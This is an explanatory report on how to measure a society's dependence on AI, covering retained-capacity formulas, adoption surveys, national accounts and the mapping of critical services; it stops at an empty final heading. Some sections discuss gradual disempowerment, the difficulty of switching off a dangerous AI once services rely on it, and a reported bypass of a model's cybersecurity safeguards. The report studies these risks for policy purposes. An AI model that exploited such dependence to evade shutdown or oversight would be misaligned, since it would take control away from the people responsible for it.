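# How to measure a society's dependence on AI, and whether the measures can warn in time

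## What it means for a society to depend on AI

A society depends on AI to the extent that its services would stop, or fall below their normal level, if the AI systems behind them went away. "AI" here means machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text and computer code and is the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, but banks also use machine learning to spot fraud and hospitals use it to read scans. Relevant work comes from financial regulators, who have defined precise terms for how long a bank can go without its systems, and from writers on AI risk, who ask the broader and vaguer question of whether people could still take back the work they have handed to machines.

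### Which service, and which loss

The sentence "hospitals depend on AI" is neither true nor false until someone names a service and a loss. A withdrawal scenario is a stated loss of AI: which systems go, with how much notice, and for how long. Retained capacity is the share of the service's normal output that its operator could still deliver under that scenario, and dependence is the remainder:

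D(s, w) = 1 − R(s, w)

Here s is the service, w is the withdrawal scenario, and R is the retained capacity, a number between 0 and 1. A service that keeps 90% of its usual output in one scenario has a dependence of 0.1 in that scenario, but its dependence may be very different in another.

Suppose a bank that handles card payments uses language models to answer customers, sort disputed payments and help its engineers maintain software. It also uses a separate machine-learning model to score every payment for fraud before approving it. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

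| Withdrawal scenario (no notice) | Effect on card payments | Retained capacity | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language-model supplier, three hours | The chat assistant stops and customers queue for staff; payments go through | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All language models, one month | Disputes and blocked cards pile up; engineers fix faults more slowly | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| All machine learning, for good | Fraud scoring stops; crude written rules turn away many honest payments | 0.60 at first, 0.80 after a year | 0.40, then 0.20 |

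The month without language models would hurt a translation agency far more than it hurts this bank. A year's notice would make the effect in the last row much smaller, since the bank could hire investigators and write better rules before the switch-off. For real services, analysts can estimate retained capacity by examining what could replace AI, or by observing what happens during outages, bans and switch-off tests.

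Only output of acceptable quality should count. The bank could push the last row back up to 1.00 by approving every payment, but thieves would start exploiting this within days. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, says in its statement on operational resilience that continuing a service through a disruption can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot vouch for the integrity of its data.

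The scenario also has to state who else loses the same systems. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, all reported faults within about an hour and a half of one another, according to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*. Each cleared them in two to three hours or a little more. SpaceX confirmed an outage at its Memphis data centre that hit Grok, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Some users suspected that people locked out of Grok and Claude had rushed to OpenAI as a backup, though this remains speculation. Whatever the cause, a bank that planned to switch to ChatGPT if it lost Claude would have found its backup faulty too. It would retain a different amount of capacity with one supplier down than with all three down.

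The same outage helps to separate dependence from adoption, which is the share of people, firms or tasks that use AI, regardless of what would happen if they stopped. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a report in a Slovenian computer magazine, added Google's Gemini to the list of failed services and remarked, with some surprise, that the world did not stop. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the incident showed AI becoming operational infrastructure. They can both be right, because heavy use went with little visible dependence for three hours on one Thursday, but the incident did not show what a month-long outage would have done.

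Reliance on a particular supplier is a third thing. A firm that buys all its AI services from Anthropic but could move to a rival in an afternoon relies heavily on Anthropic but hardly depends on it. Another firm may spread its work over four suppliers and still be unable to operate without language models. A person's emotional or habitual dependence on a chatbot, like that of the participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) who felt "almost" helpless without one, concerns individual wellbeing. It counts here only where it leaves a service short of people who can do the work.

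A useful measure of a whole society's dependence on AI lists its critical services, those whose interruption quickly endangers lives, safety or the economy, and gives the retained capacity of each under each scenario. No single figure is sensible, because an average retained capacity of 0.95 across all services could hide a hospital service at 0.20.

### The point of loss

Whether a low retained capacity leads to disaster depends largely on how far a service can fall before people suffer serious harm, and on how long they can tolerate the reduced service.

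Regulators call a declared limit of this kind an impact tolerance. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to an important business service, measured by a length of time along with any other relevant metric. A firm may state that it will not tolerate delivering less than a certain percentage of normal capacity for longer than a certain period, which is nearly a limit on retained capacity. Firms must set the tolerance assuming that a disruption will happen, ignoring its cause and probability. They must also be able to stay within it in "severe but plausible" scenarios, whether or not an outside supplier provides part of the service.

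An impact tolerance is the level of disruption that an operator or regulator has declared bearable. For these firms, it is judged by the danger to the firm's own soundness, to insurance policyholders or to UK financial stability. The minimum service level is broader. It is the lowest output of a service that society can bear, whether or not anyone has declared it. For example, ten banks could each stay within their own tolerance while their combined disruptions left a country without enough working bank cards.

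With M for the minimum service level, T for the time society can bear a shortfall below it, and B for the time operators would need to bring output back up to M without the withdrawn AI, a service has passed the point of loss under a given scenario when

R < M and B > T.

In the bank example, society might be able to bear card payments at 70% of normal, but anything lower for five days at most. Permanent loss of machine learning would leave the bank at 60%. If it could hire staff and tighten its rules enough to reach 70% in three days, society could bear the disruption. If that took four months, the service would be past the point of loss. The second condition doesn't matter in a short outage, because the AI returns and ends the shortfall before T runs out.

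Nothing visible happens when a service crosses this line. Its output with AI may be at a record high on the day its output without AI becomes impossible to recover. This makes a measure's warning time, the interval between its first signal and the loss, very important.

Rebuilding lost abilities also takes longer than managers tend to assume. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, describes organisations that expect their old abilities to return once the system is gone, but find that they are short of skilled staff, have lost tacit knowledge and have people who no longer trust their own judgment. A participant in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who went without language models, had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted they could. Such a person has no old skill to recover, so rebuilding takes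 as long as training a beginner.

Some evidence suggests that people's ability to take over from AI can weaken quickly. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that endoscopists who had worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks detected 21% fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, once the AI was gone. In the paper's own mathematical model, human capability holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses. That threshold is specific to the model and can't be assumed to hold for any actual service. The sudden collapse is the more worrying result, because a measure that assumes steady decline would miss it.

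### Why anyone would withdraw AI

Some withdrawals are accidents, like the September outage. An attacker might also disable a supplier or corrupt a model so badly that its users are afraid to run it. A supplier might go bankrupt, or a government might order a system shut down.

That last case has already occurred. Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on them three days later, after Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Financial Express' *US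 lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reports that the notice was a matter of hours and that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, reportedly lost access to Mythos. Most customers had used these versions for only three days, too short a time to dismantle whatever they had used before. The same order would have been a harder test two years into a model's life, when those earlier systems were gone.

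The remaining reason is that the AI itself is behaving dangerously. A common reply is that people can always switch a computer off. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that this works if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating an even greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last condition. An organisation can keep its legal authority, its physical access and a working switch, and still have no acceptable way to carry on once the AI is off.

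A simple expected-loss rule shows how much dependence discourages a regulator from switching off a system. Let D be the dependence, p the probability that the system is doing serious harm, H the loss if that harm continues, and V the value of the whole service over the period it would be off. Switching off is worthwhile when pH > DV, or when p exceeds DV/H. If H is ten times V, the regulator should act at a suspicion of 0.2% when dependence is 0.02, but only at 4% when dependence is 0.40. For any fixed H and V, twenty times the dependence raises the threshold twentyfold. Real losses probably climb faster than this once output drops below the minimum service level, which would make the regulator even more reluctant to act.

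Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over make an interruption less harmful, which in this report's terms raises R.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument that societies could slide into a position they cannot leave. The argument does not require a rogue machine or a sudden jump in capability. It holds that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Firms need workers, whose wages pay for what firms sell, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century.

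If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for most of that human work, institutions will need people less and face less pressure to look after them. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Failures in one area can also worsen those in another, because a firm that no longer needs workers can still use its money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if this process goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and the loss may be permanent.

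Their closest existing parallel is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income and so needs its citizens less. The parallel fits the claim about taxation fairly well, but Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. That suggests explicit controls such as elections can survive when the implicit ones weaken, at least if the explicit controls were already strong and people still do the governing.

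Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content created by AI, and the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI systems. For politics, they suggest measures including the complexity of legislation, as a rough proxy for whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces.

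These indicators measure AI's influence, which can differ from a society's dependence on it. A company might let AI make every major decision while keeping a full board and staff who could take the decisions back tomorrow. Its retained capacity would be high, but the Kulveit indicator would be alarming. A water utility where people make all the decisions might be unable to run for a day without one obscure forecasting model, and none of the proposed indicators would detect this. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open where the tipping points lie, so it is not yet clear whether a reading of, say, 15% on any of these scales is cause for concern.

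One mechanism in their paper, anticipatory disinvestment, does connect the two ideas. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it before the automation arrives. Retained capacity can then start falling while adoption is still low, so adoption figures may not warn of the decline in time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, similarly argues that many small decisions by individuals to rely on AI could dismantle the skills a society needs to function without it. That mechanism is plausible, but it has not been measured as a trend.

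### The comparison with electricity

Societies already depend almost totally on electricity, and they accept it. If the power went out for a month, the bank's card payments would fall to roughly zero, a dependence of about 1.00, far above anything in the table. Few people think this is a reason to have kept gas lighting, because the benefits of electricity are enormous and maintaining a complete non-electric economy in reserve would be extremely expensive. If AI turns out to be as useful, depending heavily on it could be just as sensible.

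The objection is a good one, because the formula is easy to misread. Dependence measures how much a society would lose if a scenario happened, not how likely the scenario is. A society can be totally dependent under a scenario that hardly anyone expects and still cope well with the scenarios that do occur. Blackouts, for example, are mostly local and short, hospitals have diesel generators for the short ones, and engineers know how to restart a grid. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise give weight to experience in aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance, where institutions learned to manage serious hazards, but they note that past adaptation does not show that institutions will adapt in time to a particular use of AI.

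People who think dependence on AI deserves special concern answer that a society may need to stop the AI system it depends on. When a storm cuts the power, everyone wants it back, and restoring it solves the problem. If an AI system is the hazard, restoring it is the wrong response, and the more a society depends on the system, the longer it will hesitate to shut it down.

This reply is right about some cases but overstated as a general rule. Japan had to stop part of its electricity generation after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Nuclear reactors had supplied about 30% of its power before the accident, and by May 2012 none were running. The country managed by importing fuel and using less electricity, at considerable cost, because it had other ways to generate power that did not share the reactors' danger. A society that depends on AI can likewise switch models when the problem is in one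 model and another can do its work.

That escape stays open only if the substitute does not share the fault. Sienicki and Sienicki require a fallback to be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover, and the June suspension shows how hard that may be. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* reports that, according to Anthropic's own tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were also able to find those flaws in the software and repeat the demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. If it is true, though, a government applying the same reasoning consistently would have had to withdraw several suppliers' models at once, and a bank that had arranged to switch from one to another would have lost its backup too.

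The disagreement is about how likely it is that people will need to stop AI systems as a class, or at least many that share a flaw. Someone who thinks this very unlikely can reasonably treat AI like electricity and prepare mainly for short outages, with a second supplier as the backup instead of a diesel generator. But anyone who puts the chance at even a few percent has reason to want critical services, though not every service, to have a fallback that contains no AI, and to keep staffing and practicing it through years when it looks like waste.

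## Measuring how much AI is used

Governments and companies measure AI adoption far more often than anyone measures what people can still do without AI, so people usually use adoption figures to judge how dependent a society has become. These figures are easy to collect but also easy to misread, because small choices about whom to ask and what to ask can change the result severalfold.

### Firms, workers or hours

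*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three survey estimates of US adoption in late 2025, which range from 18% to 78%. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million firms in rotation, put adoption at 18% of firms. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) for their jobs. Based on a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, 78% of workers were employed at firms that used AI, whether or not they used it themselves.

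Firm size accounts for some of the gap. Companies with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they adopt AI more than small firms do. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit counted are probably the main cause. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that uses extra questions from the Bureau's own survey, reports adoption by 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employees, which is still 46 points below the Atlanta figure. Allen also mentions, without estimating the size of either effect, that executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, and that they may feel pressure to present AI as a success.

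| What the figure counts (US, November 2025 to January 2026) | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who use it every day | 12% | Allen |
| Workers employed at a firm that uses AI, according to executives | 78% | Allen |

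Counts of firms that use AI can miss dependence among their workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function, and that some of this use happened without formal adoption by the firm. A manager can truthfully report that the firm has not adopted AI while its staff rely on a chatbot every day. The firm is then unlikely to have arranged a fallback, because it does not know it uses the tool.

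International comparisons can also mislead because surveys cover firms of different sizes. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports Eurostat's 2025 figure of 20% of firms, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also estimates 20% for its members in 2025. Both figures look close to the American 18%, but they leave out firms with fewer than ten employees. The Census Bureau includes those firms, and about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees.

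### What the wording does

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". Allen's figures imply that just under 10% said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then began asking about a firm's use of AI in "any of its business functions". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the Census data, gives 17.3% for the first survey with the new wording, which covered 3 to 16 November.

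Few firms could have changed their behaviour that quickly. A furniture factory that used a chatbot to write advertisements could accurately answer "no" to the old question but had to answer "yes" to the new one. Allen's breakdown by industry fits this explanation. When the question changed, reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services, where office work is the product.

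Joining the two series would show a boom that did not happen. The old series could also mislead in the other direction. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show adoption falling among large companies. The software developer Simon Willison updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). His update shows adoption among firms with 250 or more employees at about 12% under the old question in September 2025, about 30% under the new one by February 2026, and nearly 41% by October. Because the question changed between the first two figures, only the rise from 30% to 41% measures a change in use.

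The newer series, read on its own, shows steady growth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports use of between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's table puts it near 22% in July and at 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October.

The wording changed again on 19 October, after an executive order signed in September told federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". The Bureau began asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase in "do not know" answers, but the increase affects how to read the total, because the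 share saying "yes" among firms that gave a definite answer rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the next survey, which covered the fortnight to 1 November, 25.0% of all firms said "yes".

### How intensively people use it

A yes-or-no survey counts a firm where one person tried a chatbot once the same as a firm that relies on AI throughout its work. Measures of intensity are meant to separate the two, starting with how often people use AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers had used generative AI for work, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% used it every day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

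Depth of use inside firms is similarly modest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of US firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These alumni are not typical small-business owners, so the gap between the two figures is more useful than either alone.

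Unlike surveys, AI companies' usage logs don't depend on people's memory and honesty. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies that sort samples of conversations with Claude and ChatGPT by type of task. Outsiders cannot inspect the conversations, for good privacy reasons, so they have to trust the company's sampling and sorting. Each company also sees only its own customers. If lawyers moved from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's logs would show a decline in legal work even though lawyers were using AI as much as before.

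Spending is harder to exaggerate. Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a comparison by a technology investor, gives Ramp's figure for September 2026 as 55.9%, more than double the Census figure for about the same time. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American business. Its measure also misses free accounts and AI features built into software the firm already buys, and it counts a $20 subscription the same as a $2 million contract. Totalling the dollars would fix the last problem, but when prices fall, a firm can use more AI while spending less.

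Software companies also measure the share of new code that AI writes, and Google and Anthropic have both announced such figures. Outsiders cannot verify these figures because each company decides how to count lines that AI suggested and a programmer then rewrote, and has commercial reasons to count them as AI-written. A deeper problem is that lines of code do not measure useful output.

### What national accounts miss

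Economists normally use national accounts, the statistics behind GDP, to trace how industries rely on one another. If a steel strike is likely, they can look up which industries buy steel and how much, but they cannot yet look up the same information for AI.

AI use is hard to measure partly because of how accountants and statisticians classify spending. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that when a firm builds its own models, cleans its data or retrains its staff, US accounts mostly record the spending as a running cost rather than an asset. Software price indexes are too coarse to register a product that doubles in usefulness at the same price. Many people also use AI without paying. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures from May 2025 showing that about 15.5 million of OpenAI's roughly 400 million weekly users paid for its standard subscription.

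Coyle and Poquiz's most relevant point for dependence is about intermediate inputs, the things a firm buys and uses up in making its own product, like a baker's flour. AI services are intermediate inputs for most firms that use them, so they ought to appear in the tables that show what each industry buys from every other. But statistical agencies don't collect data on which AI services firms buy, and existing surveys lump them in with other software. Even a perfect record of purchases would not show AI that comes built into a search engine or an office suite. As a first step, the latest international accounting standard, from 2025, lists AI as a distinct type of software.

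Even better tables would miss some of the ways a society comes to depend on a technology. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of the steam engine. Tables from the early nineteenth century would have shown cotton mills buying more engines and selling more cotton, but not the move from cottages to factories that made the engines indispensable. A small entry can also hide a large dependence. For example, a bank spends relatively little on electricity but depends on it heavily.

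Brookings proposes a quicker fix, an index based on the tokens that AI companies already count. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process. Companies would convert their counts into a common unit and report totals by industry and region, without naming customers, under rules set by the US standards agency, NIST. The index would be far more timely than a revised GDP and would show which industries were exposed to a given supplier, but it would miss models that organisations run on their own computers. Tokens also measure effort more than results, so an AI agent that works all night without fixing a bug may use more of them than one that fixes it in a minute.

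### From use to loss

In a hypothetical example, two firms each report that 90% of their staff use AI. Staff at the first, an engineering consultancy, spend an average of 1.2 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks where AI helps, mostly emails and summaries. Those tasks take twice as long without it. At the second, a translation agency, software drafts every text, and a translator checks 8,000 words a day but could translate only 2,400 a day from scratch. Both firms then lose access to all language models for a month without notice.

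Let *h* be the share of working time that staff spend on tasks done with AI, and *k* the number of times longer those tasks take without it. If working hours stay fixed and quality has to stay the same, retained capacity is

R = 1 / (1 + h(k − 1))

For the consultancy, h is 0.03 and k is 2, so R is 0.97 and the firm loses 3% of its output. For the agency, h is 1 and k is 3.33, so R is 0.30 and it loses 70%. An adoption survey would record both firms the same way.

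Intensity measures are an improvement because they estimate h, but they do not estimate k, which also matters. If the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey are typical, h for their own work is about 0.04, and even a k of 3 would leave them with 93% of their output. The formula also assumes that people do the work and AI speeds them up, so it fails for the bank's fraud model in the previous section. No employee spends time with that model, so h would be zero in staff surveys, however many payments the bank would lose without it.

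Hardly any survey asks directly what would be lost without AI. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, came close in 2026, when 78% of small firms that used AI told it that limiting access would slow their growth (reprinted in Texas Border Business, *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*, 2026). The Chamber campaigns against a patchwork of state AI laws, so it has an interest in this result, and "slow" could mean anything from 1% to 50%. A more useful question would specify a scenario and ask firms what percentage of their normal output they could maintain.

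Software development is the best-documented case of heavy use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, combining public activity with Microsoft's internal records of tool use. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because so many developers in the adopters' own year were already using AI privately. Developers who used all three generations of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes, and worked on 50% more projects. Their releases, the finished versions that users install, rose by only 30%.

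The first and last of these figures cover slightly different tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who still have to review the code and decide what to ship. They also found that new apps multiplied in four app marketplaces, but total use of apps in their first three months did not grow.

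The share of code written by AI can overstate dependence on it. Agents that work alongside a person raised the number of lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. If developers typed as many lines by hand as before, AI wrote 741 of every 841 lines, or 88%. Yet if the developers went back to their old way of working, releases would fall from 120% of their earlier level to 100%, a loss of only 17%.

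The weak point is the assumption that they could go back. Demirer and colleagues measured what happened when developers gained AI, not what happened when they lost it. Their own model suggests that the two could differ sharply. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI-assisted code arriving at each stage and the human work needed to take it further, which means that a surplus of one does very little to make up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage, with equal weights for simplicity, this gives

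Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code written, H the human reviewing, and Y the finished output, all equal to 1 before AI. Raise X tenfold and Y reaches only 1.26, and no amount of extra code pushes it higher. Take the AI away, let X return to 1, and retained capacity is 1/1.26, or 0.79. But suppose developers have lost practice and can now write only half the code they once could. Then X is 0.5, Y drops to 0.61, and retained capacity is 0.48. The shortage of reviewers that kept the gains small does nothing to cushion the loss.

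So the same adoption figure, and even the same code share, can occur with a dependence of 0.21 or 0.52. The two values differ because of what the developers can still do by hand, which neither measure records.

### Near 100%

As adoption approaches 100%, asking firms whether they use AI becomes less useful for distinguishing between them. In information theory, one firm's answer provides an average of one bit of information when half of firms use AI, the most a yes-or-no question can provide. At 90% adoption it provides 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08.

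The adoption rate's failure to show changes over time is worse than its failure to show differences between firms. Over five years, the engineering consultancy could become much like the translation agency, handing AI its drawings, then its calculations, then its checks, and still report 90% adoption every year. Adoption cannot rise much above 90%, but dependence can rise from 0.03 to 0.70.

American firms as a whole, at 25%, are far from this ceiling, but some groups are close. Goldman Sachs's alumni are at 86%, and Benaich notes that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisations. For groups like these, another percentage point of adoption adds almost no information, so researchers have to measure hours of use and the functions that use AI, and test how people work without it.

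### How fast use spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however quickly the models improve. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and jobs to suit the motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations using AI to need similarly slow changes. If they are right, societies have more time to decide which fallbacks to keep.

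AI use appears to be spreading quickly among firms in the 2026 figures. The share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months, measured with the same survey wording. If it kept rising by the same amount each month, it would pass 50% in late 2029. In the EU, the share rose from 13.5% to 20% between 2024 and 2025. Firms have also become better at predicting their use of AI. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% of firms did.

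Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between starting to use a technology and reorganising around it, and these numbers are compatible with their view. On reorganisation, the evidence mostly supports them. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, most firms that had adopted AI used it in only a few functions, and Demirer and colleagues found human bottlenecks in the industry that uses AI most. However, much of this evidence dates from 2025 or early 2026, and AI agents that can do a whole job in its existing steps may need less reorganisation than electric motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be much harder to defend if software releases began to grow as fast as commits, or if the typical firm went from using AI in three functions to ten in a couple of years.

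Even if they are right about the benefits, the ability to manage without AI could fade much faster, through the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. That is somewhat reassuring, but a firm can keep its headcount steady while cancelling its trainee programme.

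## Finding the critical services that rely on AI

Adoption figures count an advertising agency and a water company the same way. To estimate dependence, analysts have to start from one service, find the AI it uses, judge how badly it needs that AI, and find out who supplies it. Because services rely on one another, analysts also have to work out how far a loss in one would spread.

### Mapping a service

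The analyst begins by listing the critical services. In the United States, the list can start from the 55 "national critical functions" that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has identified, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*. Functions, such as supplying water, make a better starting point than companies, because many companies may share one function and a large company may perform several. The analyst also chooses a unit of output for each service, such as litres of safe water delivered per day, so that "70% of normal output" has a clear meaning.

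The analyst then lists the AI components that each service uses. Some have their own contracts and are easy to find. Others are built into software that the organisation bought for another purpose, sometimes through a routine update, so the analyst has to ask vendors which features use machine learning. The analyst also has to ask staff which AI tools they use without permission. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposes an indicator for the exposure hidden in purchased software: the share of a firm's bought-in applications that rely on AI. The Board also found that firms classify even visible components inconsistently. When firms have modified a supplier's model, some classify it as "third-party" and others as "internally developed".

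The analyst then rates how much the service needs each component. Many organisations use labels such as "high materiality", which are quick to assign but hard to compare between firms. It takes longer to estimate how much capacity the service would keep if a component were withdrawn in a stated scenario, but the analyst can compare that estimate with the minimum service level. Components whose loss would push the service below that level can then be dealt with first. The Financial Stability Board warns that judging criticality requires a deep understanding of how AI fits into a firm's operations, and that surveys alone may not be enough.

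Finally, the analyst traces the suppliers, and the suppliers' suppliers. A bank may buy a chatbot from a software company that pays an AI company for a language model. The AI company rents computers from a cloud company, which buys its chips from Nvidia. The Financial Stability Board divides this chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. If the cloud company fails, the chatbot stops within seconds, but if the chip maker fails, existing systems keep running and the effects build up over months. The analyst can't trace the whole chain through contracts, because firms use open-source software and pre-trained models without any formal agreement with the people who made them.

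The table shows what a finished map might look like for an invented water utility that loses each component for a month without notice.

| AI component | How the utility acquired it | Supply chain | Retained capacity without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast that schedules the pumps | Inside its pump-control software | Software vendor, cloud company X | 0.70 |
| Leak detection | Its own contract | Specialist firm, cloud company X | 0.95 |
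| Chat assistant for customers | Its own contract | AI company, cloud company Y | 1.00 |

A manager who checked only AI contracts would find the leak detector and the chat assistant but miss the forecast, which matters most. Tracing the suppliers also shows that a failure at cloud company X would remove both the forecast and the leak detector. Multiplying the two figures gives a retained capacity of about 0.67, but the true figure could be lower because the engineers who would schedule pumps by hand may be the same people who would go out looking for leaks.

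### Power, water, transport and communications

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that AI use in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to manage its risks. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher now. They contrast a faulty AI model at a bank, which might send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a faulty AI control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water.

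That comparison understates what a bank can lose, as the fraud-scoring example earlier in this report suggests. It also leaves open the crucial question of whether the utility's operators could still run the pumps by hand. Pendleton and colleagues give a reason to expect that this will get harder. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course, and they argue that remedies will become much more expensive if operators wait. Their argument fits the rebuilding problems described earlier, but it concerns only the direction of change, and they do not estimate retained capacity for any sector.

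The map has to cover individual components, because the kind of use matters as much as the sector. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that utilities use AI to balance electrical load and detect anomalies in the grid, while transport systems use it to coordinate traffic and predict disruptions. If an anomaly detector fails, the grid keeps running with less warning of faults, but if load balancing fails, operators have to take over at once or fall back on ordinary software. An entry reading "energy: uses AI" would hide this difference.

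Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and critical services depend on each other. AI needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications, and those services increasingly use AI. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible, so that a failure in one component does not take down the rest.

SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a report in which Americans for Responsible Innovation calls on the US government to treat AI models, data centres and specialised hardware as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading on their security. The group argues that other sectors are already so entangled with AI that a single attack could cascade across several industries. Designation would unlock federal resources to protect the suppliers, but someone would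 still have to map each service to find out which hospitals or water utilities could manage without those suppliers.

### Government inventories

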